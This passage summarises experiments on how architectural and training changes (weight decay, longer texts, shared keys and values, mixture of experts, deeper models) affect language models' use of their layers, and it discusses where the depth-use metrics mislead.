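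All four reduced the variance of the last layer's output, and moderate amounts improved both the models and their scores:

| Change | Perplexity | Causal score | Permutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0 to 0.1 | 15.63 → 14.83 | 0.25 → 0.31 | 0.41 → 0.52 |
| Training texts from 256 to 2,048 tokens | 18.51 → 14.51 | 0.24 → 0.30 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| All heads share one set of keys and values | 14.52 → 14.47 | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.51 → 0.63 |
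| Mixture of experts, 1B active parameters | 14.52 → 13.82 | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.51 → 0.61 |

Lower variance alone doesn't explain these gains. Raising weight decay further, to 1.0, reduced the variance again, but perplexity worsened to 15.55 and the causal score fell to 0.20. The mixture of experts also has 7 billion parameters in total, compared with about 1 billion in the ordinary model, which is enough reason to expect it to predict text better. Muhtar and colleagues describe the link between sparsity and depth use mostly as an association.

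They then combined longer texts, more weight decay, shared keys and values, and a mixture of experts in a 32-layer model. Doubling the depth from 16 to 32 layers at a constant 1.2 billion parameters had lowered average accuracy on two benchmarks by half a point and reduced the share of layers that a linear approximation can't replace from 0.75 to 0.53. With the combined changes, accuracy rose to 44.1 per cent, more than four points above the 16-layer model, and the share returned to 0.75, which corresponds to about 24 effective layers, compared with 12 in the shallower model. Because the changes build on one another, the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from better use of depth.

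Higher scores therefore often go with better performance when models have the same depth and similar size, but this pattern does not hold in other comparisons. When Muhtar and colleagues added layers at a fixed width in the earlier experiments, the deeper models had lower scores but slightly better perplexity. An ordinary 400M model has a higher permutation score than an ordinary 1B model (0.54 against 0.51), although its perplexity is three points worse.

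Some scores also fail to detect a broken model. With a weight decay of 3.0, perplexity rose to 773, meaning the model had learned almost nothing useful. Its causal score correctly dropped to 0.03, but a linear approximation still couldn't replace 63 per cent of its layers, a higher share than in the working 32-layer model. When the loss is already very high, a further increase from replacing a layer is poor evidence that the layer was doing useful computation.

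Even where scores and performance rise together, more composition may not be the cause. Causal scores also rise when updates become larger relative to the residual stream, as happens when the stream grows less and the updates stay the same length. None of these studies corrects its causal scores for update size.
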